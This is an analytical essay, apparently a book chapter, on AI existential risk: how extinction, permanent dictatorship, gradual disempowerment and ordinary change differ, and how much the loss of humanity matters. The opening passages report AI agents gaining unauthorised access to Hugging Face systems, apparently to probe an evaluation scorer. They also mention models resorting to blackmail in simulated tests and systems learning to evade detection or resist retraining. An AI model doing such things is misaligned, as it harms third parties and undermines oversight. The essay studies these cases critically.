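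They also support the claim that AI systems sometimes pursue ends that their developers did not authorise. It is less clear how strange those ends were. METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, which is close to the task OpenAI had given them. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, urge caution about related evidence from simulated tests in which language models resorted to blackmail. They argue that the models had learned from human texts how people behave when they hold all the leverage, so the results can be explained without assuming alien goals. They still consider AI dangerous, because it could apply familiar human strategies of coercion faster and on a larger scale than people can.

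The evidence on power-seeking is mixed. The agents gained access to other people's systems as a means to an end, which instrumental convergence predicts. But access that helps with a test is much less than lasting control over people, and METR's finding about the scorer does not suggest that the agents sought such control.

On the fourth step, people did stop the agents, though not quickly. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and then moved to contain them. Anthropic disclosed its incidents more than three months after the earliest one. Those incidents happened partly because somebody had set up the evaluations wrongly. None of these events supports the fifth step, permanence, because people investigated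 and ended them.

Carlsmith called such events "warning shots" five years earlier. His examples included AI systems that break out of contained environments or gain access to resources without permission. He thought that they should alarm people and that it was better for them to come early, but he gave three reasons why they might not be enough. Developers may correct the behaviour without correcting the goal behind it. More capable systems may get better at predicting which attempts people will catch, so a year without incidents could mean that the problem has been solved or has become harder to see. And some developers may press on even if others pause, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did for a time in 2026. He notes that the climate is still warming even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

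### How hard it would be to kill everyone

Even a successful attack on a company falls far short of human extinction. In a 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, examined whether AI could cause extinction. Lead author Michael Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to find one, considering nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate damage to the climate.

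The obstacle each time was that humans are numerous, adaptable and spread over the whole planet. A disease that killed 9,999 people out of every 10,000 would still leave about 800,000 alive. According to Vermeer, an AI would need to have human extinction as an objective, control the physical systems that could bring it about, win people's help while hiding its purpose, and keep running once nobody was left to maintain it. The last condition is especially demanding because people supply the electricity and spare parts that computers need. RAND did not show that extinction is impossible, but The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) summarises the findings as showing that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity by itself, though it could cause considerable devastation with enough access and authority.

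A commenter on the LessWrong reply *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that the analysis leaves out loss of control. Once an AI system rules a population, it can order some people to kill others, as governments have done in past genocides. It could also spend decades replacing its human maintainers with machines before harming anyone.

This is a good answer to RAND's scenarios, in which a functioning civilization can still fight back. But it makes extinction easier only by assuming that AI has already taken control, so all the doubts about the first four steps of the decisive route also apply to it. RAND's analysis casts little doubt on the rest of that route, since permanent disempowerment need not kill anyone. Carlsmith's argument also doesn't require any system to aim at extinction, since humans might die because machines had taken the land and energy that people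 need.

### The accumulative route

Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that the usual focus on a single decisive event has left another danger largely unexamined. On her accumulative hypothesis, AI causes smaller disruptions, such as disinformation, surveillance, discrimination and job losses, that gradually weaken society until a further event triggers an irreversible collapse. People usually discuss these disruptions as problems of AI ethics.

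She borrows her method from systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a system affect one another. A disturbance in one part spreads through the links to others and may grow as it spreads. Past a threshold, the whole system can change abruptly.

A small electricity network shows how this works. Three power lines, each able to carry 100 units, share a load of 180. If one line fails, the other two carry 90 each and the lights stay on. Over the years demand rises to 210, which the three lines still carry at 70 each. Now the same fault puts 105 units on each of the remaining lines, and they fail too. Rising demand has used up the spare capacity that let the network survive the fault, without customers noticing.

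Kasirzadeh suggests that AI could use up the spare capacity of several parts of society at once. She concentrates on the economy, politics and the military, which are closely linked. Automation may enrich the wealthy and leave others worse off. Governments may use AI to watch their citizens and respond to any resistance with more surveillance, which further weakens democratic institutions. Military rivalry influences which technologies states fund.

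In her main scenario, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people own more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Forged videos and personalised propaganda are so common that people can't be sure a message from a friend is genuine. Many censor themselves because they assume somebody is watching. Criminals use the internet-connected refrigerators and mirrors in people's homes to get into other networks. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one, each with its own technology and finance. None of these problems is existential, and society still functions.

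Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Billions of people lose electricity, and already unstable financial markets crash. Protests and riots follow. After years of disinformation, people distrust one another and their governments, so efforts to restore order fail. Errors in the AI systems that run hospitals and communication networks were minor in normal times but now make matters worse. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A society with working institutions and some mutual trust might have recovered from the same cyberattack within months.

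To the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects, Kasirzadeh replies that no earlier civilization was so interconnected. She points to COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains around the world. Close connections explain how a collapse could reach every country at once, leaving no unharmed neighbour to help as the Shoshone helped the Crow, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. The world recovered from COVID-19 even though it spread everywhere. In terms of Sienicki and Sienicki's formula, the scenario gives reasons to expect a catastrophe but few reasons to think that humanity could not avoid the existential endpoints afterwards.

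Another objection is that nobody could track so many small harms and predict their combined effect. Kasirzadeh answers that the world is this complicated, and that researchers should use simulations to look for thresholds and early warning signs. Until they find some, the hypothesis will be hard to test, because almost any harm from AI could count as a step towards collapse, and a society that has not collapsed could always be closer to collapse than it looks.

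### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could lose power without any collapse, and perhaps even while incomes rise. It begins by arguing that large institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions need people to do the work. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason may matter more and is easier to overlook, because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could do without people.

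**The economy.** Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and for over a century workers have received about 60 per cent of national income. So the economy consists mostly of people making things for other people. Someone can buy a coffee because she has money, and she usually has money because somebody needs her work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others, but AI could take over the new tasks too.

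Humanity could be disempowered without any firm intending it. A company that keeps humans in charge of every decision may lose to one that doesn't. Young people also have less reason to spend years learning a skill that a machine will soon have. In an economic model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt, wages rise at first as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete. If the model is right, years of good wages would not be evidence that workers were safe.

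People might continue to live well on investments or government payments while a growing share of the economy served other purposes. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It could become absolute if AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. People might then have unlimited entertainment but be unable to afford somewhere to live.

**Culture.** Ideas have always needed human minds to spread. This has limited harmful ideas, because a belief that destroys every community that adopts it eventually runs out of believers. AI systems can now write, select and pass on cultural material, so an ideology could survive despite the damage it did to its human followers.

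A small example dates from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, newspapers wrote about it, and companies trained later models on this text. Other companies' models could then adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

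**The state.** Governments need taxes, soldiers and officials, and they need most people to obey the law without being forced. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need helped to make states more responsive to their citizens. A state that wants educated workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend the vote. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less, and they can often buy the loyalty of the elite and the army and ignore everyone else.

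AI could weaken governments' need for their citizens much further. Taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages, and governments could use automated police and weapons instead of people who might refuse to fire on a crowd. With enough surveillance, a government could break up a protest before it started. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to draft and explain the laws.

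**How failure spreads.** The influence these institutions have over one another can spread a failure as well as correct it. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to shape both laws and public attitudes. If AI companies came to earn most of the world's income, they could do the same with far more money.

A well-meant remedy for one problem can also create another. Suppose that machines take most jobs and the government taxes the profits to pay everyone an income. This prevents poverty, but citizens now depend on the state for their living, and the state no longer needs their work for its revenue. If the government later stops listening to them, they will have much less power to make it listen. A government that tries to protect people from manipulative AI content likewise gains power over what they read and hear.

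Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could lose control even if every AI system obeys its owner, because owners also have to compete. An owner who insists on understanding every decision may lose to one who leaves the machines alone. The paper cites the English landed aristocracy, which was rich and powerful when the industrial revolution began but lost ground to entrepreneurs. The example shows that wealth does not guarantee power in times of rapid change, but since the entrepreneurs were people too, it can't show that humans could lose power altogether.

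The theory may also overstate the importance of institutions' dependence on people. States pay pensions to people who will never work again, and care for people who never could. Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy. But Norway was already a democracy when it found the oil, and pensioners can vote. These cases suggest that institutions can keep serving people for some time after they come to need them less, but they do not show how long this would last if states and companies stopped needing almost everyone.

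Narayanan and Kapoor's point about slow diffusion applies here too, because gradual change gives people time to notice and respond, but that time helps only if they can still act. Each step on this route might be profitable or convenient and might leave voters and workers with slightly less leverage to reverse the next.

Permanence is the weakest part of the argument. People who still had votes and remembered having influence might regain it, as people have done under governments that tried much harder to stop them. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that the process could become effectively irreversible, and they list where the critical thresholds lie as an open question.

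## How to tell the two kinds of change apart

People who were gradually losing control of their future might mistake the process for ordinary change. Citizens of a new dictatorship might make the opposite mistake and give up while they could still win. Four tests help to tell the two kinds of change apart:

1. Scope: does the change reach everyone?
2. Depth: how much do the people it reaches lose?
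3. Recoverability: can those who remain undo or repair the loss?
4. Repairers: do people survive who can judge what happened, and do they have the power to act?

Scope and depth correspond to the two axes of Bostrom's grid. The test of repairers covers what ordinary ethical change depends on, such as memory, freedom to object and working institutions.

### Why the repairers matter most

The most useful test is whether people remain who can repair the damage. Scope alone would put the thinning of the ozone layer in the same class as extinction, and depth alone would do the same for a single murder. Permanence is part of the definition of an existential catastrophe, but it isn't enough to identify one, because ordinary change also causes many losses that nobody can undo. No reform will give a rejected job applicant her five years back, and no Crow warrior will count coups again. These changes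 are ordinary because people are still there to compensate the victims, learn from what happened and build something else.

It is also easier to check whether anyone can now repair a loss than whether the loss is permanent. Permanence depends on the whole future, while the ability to repair a loss depends on present conditions, such as whether a court can order a company to switch off an AI system and whether the company would obey.

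The other tests still matter. Imagine a worldwide traffic system that makes everyone drive on the left forever. Sweden switched from the left to the right overnight in 1967, but no country could do that under this system. The change would be permanent, affect everyone, and leave nobody able to reverse it, but it would not be a catastrophe because so little depends on which side of the road people use. Scope matters because whether anyone is left to respond depends on which group we consider. A genocide can leave no member of a people alive to repair anything, while outsiders survive who can punish the killers.

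### Six cases

| Case | Scope | Depth | Recoverability | Repairers | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | Some applicants | Jobs and careers | Mostly recoverable | Yes | Ordinary |
| Mass loss of jobs | Possibly everyone | Income and standing | Recoverable through politics | Yes, while workers keep political power | Ordinary at first |
| AI-supported national dictatorship | One country | Freedom, and for some people life | Usually recoverable | Few inside, many outside | Ordinary for humanity |
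| Permanent world dictatorship | Everyone | Freedom, and for some people life | None, by definition | At most the rulers | Existential |
| Gradual disempowerment | Everyone | Influence, perhaps not comfort | Unknown | People survive, but their power is in doubt | Existential if they can't regain influence |
| Extinction with AI successors | Everyone | Everything, for humans | None, for humans | No humans, perhaps the successors | Disputed |

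The tests give the same answer for the hiring software but different answers for mass unemployment. Mass unemployment could reach nearly everyone and ruin many lives, but people can remedy it as long as those without work can vote, organise and tax the owners of the machines. They might lose that ability. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, describes economic disempowerment as a pathway to broader human disempowerment. Two countries could therefore have the same unemployment rate and welfare payments and still belong in different rows, if the unemployed could bring down the government in only one of them.

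How deep a change gradual disempowerment seems to be depends on what one measures. Health and income might improve while people lose influence, and that loss would be easy to miss. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how institutions meant to prevent future harm can decay even without budget cuts. For example, an economist who can forecast systemic risks leaves because urgent demands keep interrupting the work. The institution keeps its name and building, but within decades nobody there can plan for the long term.

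### Value lock-in and the two dictatorships

A national dictatorship and a permanent world dictatorship might treat their subjects the same way, but people could someday end the national one. AI could make a dictatorship permanent through value lock-in, in which the values of one group or period become so fixed in powerful systems that later generations cannot change them.

Lock-in comes in degrees. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, calls it a stricter form of path dependency, in which a past choice makes the alternatives effectively inaccessible. Its examples include AI's physical infrastructure and supply chains, which are difficult and costly to change once built. A country can still abandon a data centre if it is willing to bear the cost, but it might be unable to abandon an AI system that ran its courts and army and resisted retraining.

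*The AI Risk Spectrum* illustrates the danger by supposing that developers had trained advanced AI in the 1960s, when many people would have seen nothing wrong with the moral defects it learned. Sex between men was a crime in England until 1967. If such an AI had taken over the English courts in 1960 and nobody could change its values, it might still be convicting men of that crime today.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* argues that lock-in can be harmful even if the values are good, because human values are incomplete at any given moment and whoever specifies a system's objectives has to leave something out. A charter written in 1900, for example, would have left out sustainability. Still, people are sometimes right to entrench values. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish the protection of human dignity. Germans could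 still adopt a new constitution, but a complete lock-in would remove that last resort.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes several ways a regime could lock in its values. It could keep AI supporters loyal much more easily than human ones. Advanced AI might also let people make commitments that bind them indefinitely. A world government would have no rival states, so its constitution could last for an extremely long time.

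The national dictatorship usually counts as ordinary change for humanity as a whole because it still has rivals. Neighbouring countries can shelter exiles, keep the banned books in print and sometimes invade. AI could still make such a regime much harder to overthrow from within, and if the regime conquered or outlasted its neighbours, it would move down a row in the table.

The rulers of the world dictatorship are a difficult case because they are people with power, and one of them might have a change of heart. As long as they can still alter the system, some people can repair the damage, though they are few and they benefit from it. If the rulers had irrevocably committed themselves to the system, even a repentant dictator could not change it.

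### AI successors

If AI systems killed every human being and then built a civilization of their own, somebody might be left to judge what had happened. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe covers any intelligent life from Earth, so this might not count as one. In *Democratising Risk*, a critique of how researchers study existential risk, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that the fate of enhanced or artificial successors is a different subject from human extinction. Researchers can ask living humans what sort of future they want, but they can't ask beings who don't exist yet.

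The successors would pass the test of repairers only if they understood and cared about moral reasons. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives some reason for hope, arguing that large language models are intelligent because they have already absorbed many human values. It also calls the usual extinction scenarios "astronomically implausible", arguing that no machine, however intelligent, could compute how to reach the sort of final goal they assume. But it warns that AI agents selected for their ability to grow and reproduce independently could evolve values that conflict with human ones. Successors that had outlived humanity might well be the product of such selection, since they would have to maintain and reproduce themselves without human help.

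Even good successors could repair very little. They might come to see the killing as a terrible crime, as the descendants of settlers may come to see what their ancestors did, but they could not bring anyone back. They could continue human science or music and correct their own later mistakes. This might count as continuing humanity or only as replacing it, depending partly on whether the successors have experiences, and nobody knows how to test for that. Classing this outcome with extinction is therefore safer for now. People can revise that judgment later if it proves too harsh on the successors, but if they wrongly treat the outcome as a continuation of humanity, there might be no one left to notice the mistake.

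The case would look different if people had chosen it. Suppose humans freely merged with machines over many centuries until no unmodified human remained. The result might be the same as after a massacre, but people could have stopped at every stage. The four tests apply to a change as well as its result, and this change would pass the test of repairers for as long as people could turn back.

### When the category is known only afterwards

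Nobody can confirm in a dictatorship's first decade that it is permanent. Extinction is even harder to confirm. *Endgame Philosophy* objects that an event that met Bostrom's standard could be verified only once nobody was left to verify it.

The same is partly true of the word "fatal". A doctor cannot be certain that a wound is fatal until the patient dies, but she can estimate the danger from blood loss and blood pressure. Observers of a dictatorship can likewise watch whether people are gaining or losing the power to end it. Let $r_k$ be the chance that people overthrow the regime in decade $k$, given that it has survived until then. The probability that they never overthrow it is

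$$P(\text{never}) = (1-r_1)(1-r_2)(1-r_3)\cdots$$

Suppose people have a 10 per cent chance of ending the regime in every decade. The probability that it survives for 500 years is then 0.9⁵⁰, or about half of one per cent, and over longer periods the probability keeps falling towards zero. Now suppose the regime's AI surveillance keeps improving, so that people's chance of ending it halves each decade, from 10 per cent to 5, then to 2.5, and so on. The probability of survival then levels off, and the regime has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting forever, even though people have some chance of ending it in every decade.

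The figures are invented, and no real regime follows such a simple rule. But the two regimes look identical in their first decade, and they differ in whether resistance gets harder. Observers can look for signs of this, such as whether dissidents still manage to meet, whether soldiers still refuse orders, and whether anyone outside the government can switch off its machines. They can then estimate the probability that a change is existential, instead of just labeling it, and revise that estimate as the signs change.

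### A difference of kind or of degree

North America had billions of passenger pigeons in the nineteenth century. Hunters killed them in enormous numbers, and the last one died in a Cincinnati zoo in 1914. Earlier deaths had made the population smaller, but after the last bird died, no effort could make it grow back. Many biologists think the species was doomed well before then, because the birds bred successfully only in very large colonies. If so, it passed the point of no return unnoticed, while thousands of birds were still alive.

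An existential catastrophe turns a world with some people who can recover into a world with none. That is a difference in kind, even though the change may be gradual and the exact point of no return may be impossible to find. Extinction at least has a definite last event, but disempowerment may have none, because influence can shrink without ever reaching zero.

Cremer and Kemp are more sceptical. They call the line between existential and merely catastrophic risks "hazy and arbitrary", because nobody understands human society well enough to predict which disasters will change its long-term course. Economists struggle to forecast national income even a year ahead. This is a strong objection to confidently sorting hazards into two lists, with climate change on one and AI on the other. It is a weaker objection to distinguishing between outcomes, since a historian can be certain that an empire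 fell without knowing which defeat doomed it.

### Zhao, Yang and the continuity view

Some Chinese philosophers distinguish the two kinds of change by the technology involved. Zhao Tingyang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, separates near-term worries about AI from the long-term danger of superintelligence, and considers only superintelligence an existential risk. According to Ding, in *The Bostrom of China?*, a newsletter on Chinese writing about AI, Zhao lists four near-term worries: the choices a self-driving car must make, unemployment, the alienation of people from one another, and AI weapons.

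Zhao distinguishes the two kinds of change by whether AI is self-conscious. In *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, a review of Zhao's 2022 book, Zhou explains that Zhao regards present systems as Turing machines, which carry out programs and have no point of view. A system with subjectivity and free will could reflect on its own rules and rewrite them to suit itself, along with society's norms. AI's existence could then threaten humanity's existence, which Zhao calls a problem of "de-existence".

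Zhao's division sorts worries by the kind of machine involved, and the line is probably in the wrong place. Carlsmith's argument requires only a system that plans and acts towards a goal, whether or not it is conscious. Two of Zhao's near-term worries could also lead to an existential outcome without superintelligence, because unemployment could weaken people's political power and AI weapons could keep a world dictatorship in place. The four tests instead sort worries by what happens to people.

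Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, argues against the common view that narrow AI develops smoothly into general intelligence and then superintelligence. In *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis* (2025), he compares AI's development to a rock with cracks that have not yet split it. He describes three kinds of break. The technological break is the shift from a tool to an autonomous agent. The philosophical break comes when superintelligent systems become knowers alongside humans. The ontological break concerns existence itself and includes what Yang calls a "leap of being".

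In the full article, *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析*, Yang illustrates the technological break with a robot-control model that can work out which object would serve as an improvised hammer. He takes such abilities as a sign that machines can be subjects to some degree, but this is weak evidence, since a machine could solve the problem without being a subject. For the philosophical break, he suggests that machines which learn directly from the physical world, or from other species, could gain knowledge that doesn't depend on the experience of having a human body.

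The word "leap" comes from Kierkegaard's discussion of Abraham, who trusted God enough to prepare to sacrifice his son. Zhao had written of an "upgrade of being", in which an invention opens up a new way of life. Yang finds this idea too continuous to describe superintelligence. He argues that people trust today's AI conditionally, but they might have to trust a superintelligence unconditionally. This part of his theory bears most directly on the test of repairers, because people who have to trust a system unconditionally cannot correct it. He describes his analysis as philosophical speculation about future possibilities and does not try to prove that superintelligence will exist.

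A break in Yang's sense need not be a catastrophe. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, quote Zhao's later definition of an "ontological event" as any historical event powerful enough to transform the structures of civilization and the way people exist. New technologies, institutions and beliefs can all qualify. Farming would presumably qualify too, and many people survived that change and could debate whether it was good.

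Other writers deny that there is a break. *“强人工智能”将如何改变世界*, an essay from around the time the program AlphaGo beat a leading Go player in 2016, puts losing control of existing AI in the same class as losing control of aircraft, dams or nuclear power. It limits this claim to "weak" AI, which surpasses people only in certain respects. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay on Chinese AI legislation, traces many of the risks, from biased algorithms to loss of control, to a single mismatch between a system's abilities and how wisely it uses them. It also warns lawmakers against treating all these risks as if they would arrive at once.

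The Peking University philosopher Han Shuifa extends the continuity to human beings. In *人工智能时代的人文主义* (2019), he argues that people who build AI also increase their own intellectual powers, and that humanity should consciously promote its own evolution. He accepts that superintelligence might dominate or even exterminate humanity, but thinks the prospect of continued evolution justifies a positive outlook.

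Outcomes can differ sharply even if these views are right. A river that rises at a steady rate floods a town only when it reaches the top of the bank. Even if bias and loss of control have the same cause, a court can correct bias but might be unable to correct loss of control. Han's optimism also depends on people still being there to direct their own evolution. The continuity view is most useful as a warning that something irreversible could happen without a visible break in the technology first.

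### Genocide and the lost plateau

*Endgame Philosophy* objects that Bostrom's scheme excludes genocide by definition, since a genocide destroys one people and not the whole species. The chapter argues that the perpetrators of genocide want to remake the human condition permanently by eliminating some ways of being human, which seems to fit Bostrom's own phrase about permanently curtailing potential. It also cites the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who points out that Indigenous peoples have already endured many of the hardships others now fear from climate change, including ecosystem collapse and forced relocation. A philosopher who calls the present danger unprecedented may be overlooking people who know a good deal about surviving such catastrophes.

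A partial answer is that Nazi Germany wanted to remake humanity permanently but failed because people outside its control fought it. If such a regime had won everywhere and could never fall, it would be a permanent world dictatorship, which Bostrom's definition includes.

The answer does not help a people that did not survive. Outsiders can put the killers on trial, but they cannot speak a dead language as its speakers did or carry on a way of life they never learned. One way to meet this objection is to apply the tests to a particular people as well as to humanity, with "everyone" in the first case meaning every member of that people. A completed genocide is then an existential catastrophe for that people, though not for humanity. Classifying it only by its effect on humanity would leave out what the victims lost.

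Cremer and Kemp's main criticism concerns the word "potential". In Bostrom's 2013 paper, humanity fulfils its potential only if it reaches technological maturity, roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature, and uses it well. By this definition, a society that lived sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technical progress would have suffered an existential catastrophe, in the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone. Cremer and Kemp expect many people to find that unintuitive. *Endgame Philosophy* also objects to treating such a "plateau" as a failure.

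Ord's definition avoids the problem by leaving open what humanity's potential is. He proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then take its time to decide, in what he calls the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp consider this circular, since people have to know what their potential is before they can tell what threatens it. They concede that almost nobody wants a nuclear winter and that an asteroid strike could rule out many futures people might want, but they expect disagreement beyond such cases. They also complain that the definitions never specify how much potential humanity must lose, or how certain it must be that the loss is permanent, so two analysts could apply the same definition to the same event and disagree.

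The test of repairers answers some of this, because applying it requires judging only whether people can still change direction, not where humanity ought to end up. The billion-year plateau would pass easily if its inhabitants could take up new technology whenever they wanted to, but it would fail if a machine forbade them to, however pleasant their lives were. The test is still not neutral, because it assumes that the freedom to revise one's values is important. A believer who thinks God has already revealed the final moral truth might welcome a lock-in.

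### A definition limited to extinction

Cremer and Kemp suggest that some researchers may prefer to study only extinction, since people agree more widely on how bad it would be. They would separate the scientific questions of what could cause a global catastrophe or human extinction from the ethical questions of how bad extinction would be and which societies are worth having. Researchers could then estimate the chance of extinction without first agreeing on humanity's potential. Separating the questions would also help readers. Cremer and Kemp note that the media repeatedly report Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction, though the two are meant to be very different.

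The narrower definition makes one of the six cases easier to classify. If AI successors replace humanity, that counts as extinction, and how good the successors are is a separate ethical question.

The drawback is that the category then excludes both a permanent world dictatorship and gradual disempowerment, although people could never recover from either. Cremer and Kemp offer a partial remedy, which is to start by listing dystopias that most moral theories would reject, without trying to agree on an ideal future. The list would surely include a permanent world dictatorship that tortured its opponents. It might not include a comfortable disempowerment, because some people would think it a fair exchange for an easier life. They would need to be sure of that judgement, because neither they nor their descendants could reverse the exchange.

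## What would be lost if humanity ended

The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compares three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. Most people would rank these from best to worst in that order, but Parfit was interested in the size of the differences between them. With eight billion people alive, the first war would leave 80 million survivors, roughly the population of Germany. If only deaths count, the bigger difference is between peace and the first war, and Parfit expected most people to see it that way. He thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because 80 million people could rebuild, and their descendants might go on living for a very long time. If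 the war killed everyone, none of those descendants would ever exist.

On Parfit's view, an AI catastrophe with no survivors would be far worse than one that left a few million people able to recover. If he was wrong, extinction would be the largest possible disaster but would not involve a separate kind of loss.

### What the public thinks

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of Parfit's comparison to the public. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the smaller death toll to 80 per cent, so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants first ranked the outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and everyone dying worst then said which gap was greater: between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying, or between 80 per cent and everyone dying. As Parfit had guessed, only a minority chose the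 second gap, 23 per cent of the British participants who reached this question.

The researchers suspected that people were thinking mainly of the victims and forgetting about the long term. To test this, they randomly assigned other participants to one of four altered versions. In the first, the catastrophe struck zebras instead of people. In the second, it made people sterile without killing them. In the third, the researchers reminded participants that humanity could still have a long future if anyone survived, and in the fourth, they told participants that this future would be free of war, crime and sadness. The table gives the percentage who judged the step from 80 to 100 per cent greater, with the size of each whole sample in brackets.

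| Group | Plain question | Zebras | Sterility | Reminder of the future | Excellent future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British public (1,251) | 23 | 44 | 47 | 50 | 77 |
| American public (855) | 19 | 35 | 29 | 39 | 67 |
| Oxford students (196) | 37 | – | – | – | 77 |
| People devoted to reducing existential risk (71) | 86 | – | – | – | 95 |

Every altered version raised the percentage, although the rise for sterility among Americans was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers recruited the last group partly through the effective altruism movement's newsletter, so many of those participants had probably seen Parfit's argument before.

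These results are good evidence that concern for the victims shapes people's answers, but weaker evidence that people forget the future. The reminder was close to a statement of Parfit's argument, yet half of the British and three fifths of the American participants still thought that the first 80 per cent made the greater difference. Far more people agreed with Parfit when they were promised an excellent future, but nobody can make that promise in real life. Schubert and colleagues also found that people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to agree with Parfit. They take this as a hint that more people would agree if they thought harder, though it is only a correlation.

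In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States and China about extinction within the next hundred years. In each survey, 66 to 70 per cent called it bad, fewer than one in ten called it good, and the rest thought it neither. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of the people dying. But when Americans ranked eight public issues by importance, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth, just below law and order and above transport.

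### The lives nobody would live

One argument for Parfit's ranking is that extinction would prevent an enormous number of good lives. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated in 1983 that if humanity lasted another ten million years, with a steady population and hundred-year lifespans, about 500 trillion people were still to come. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick saw nothing wrong with one person's celibacy, but he thought that if everyone refused to have children, it would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

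This argument assumes that the world gets better whenever a happy person comes into existence. In another of their surveys, Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether they agreed, and the average answer was barely above the middle of the scale. Many people also reject one of the assumption's implications, that a couple makes the world worse, at least in one respect, by deciding not to have a child who would be happy.

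The argument also assumes that future lives will be good. In 2011, in the last book he published in his lifetime, Parfit returned to the question of whether the happiness still to come would outweigh the suffering. He leaned towards yes, writing that our descendants might make the future very good. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, replies that this possibility falls well short of showing that they will.

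### Conserving humanity

A person can agree with Parfit's ranking without wanting as many people as possible. G. A. Cohen argued that we have reason to keep the valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something better. A museum director who loves a painting would not burn it to make room for a slightly finer one. Johann Frick applies the idea to humanity, which he considers valuable in itself because of its unique capacities for thought, feeling and moral action. Mogensen notes that this fits what most people seem to want. They hope humanity will continue indefinitely, but they don't want the planet to hold as many people as it can feed.

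Cohen's principle also applies to AI successors. Suppose these successors were wiser, kinder and happier than humans. A person who counts only good lives might welcome them as replacements, but someone who follows Cohen would still see a loss, just as the museum director would if someone replaced the painting.

Much else that people value would disappear with them. In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), a plague leaves one survivor, Lionel Verney, who mourns science, poetry, music and laughter as well as the people he knew. Paintings might hang in empty museums for a while, but nobody would be left to sing. In his writing on nuclear weapons, the German philosopher Günther Anders said that the dead would in a sense die again, because no one would remember that they had lived.

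Mogensen doubts that the case for conserving humanity is as strong as it looks. Cohen wanted to conserve only what is valuable on the whole, and he did not extend his principle to unjust institutions. Humans are capable of great evil and of ignoring it in others. Robert Nozick wrote in 1989 that after the Holocaust it "now would not be a special tragedy if humankind ended", because the species that did this had lost its claim to special worth. This judgement is hard to accept, since the same species included the people the Nazis murdered and those who fought to stop them.

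Mogensen's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that anyone who wants to conserve existing things of value has a reason to conserve other species too, and humans are destroying them. Over the past 500 years, mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians have died out at rates at least as high as those during the five great mass extinctions in the fossil record. Cohen's principle therefore gives a reason both to want humanity to survive and to regret much of what humanity does.

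### Scheffler's doomsday and infertility cases

In the arguments so far, the loss falls on people who will never live or on humanity as a whole. The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, argues that the end of humanity would also damage the lives of people alive now. Scheffler, who does not believe in a religious afterlife, uses the word to mean the lives of other people after one's own death.

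Scheffler thinks that a cancer researcher would be horrified to learn that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after she dies, even if she will live to a normal age and won't see it happen. Her horror would show that people care about more than their own experiences. He also doubts that she would first weigh the joy the asteroid would end against the torture it would end.

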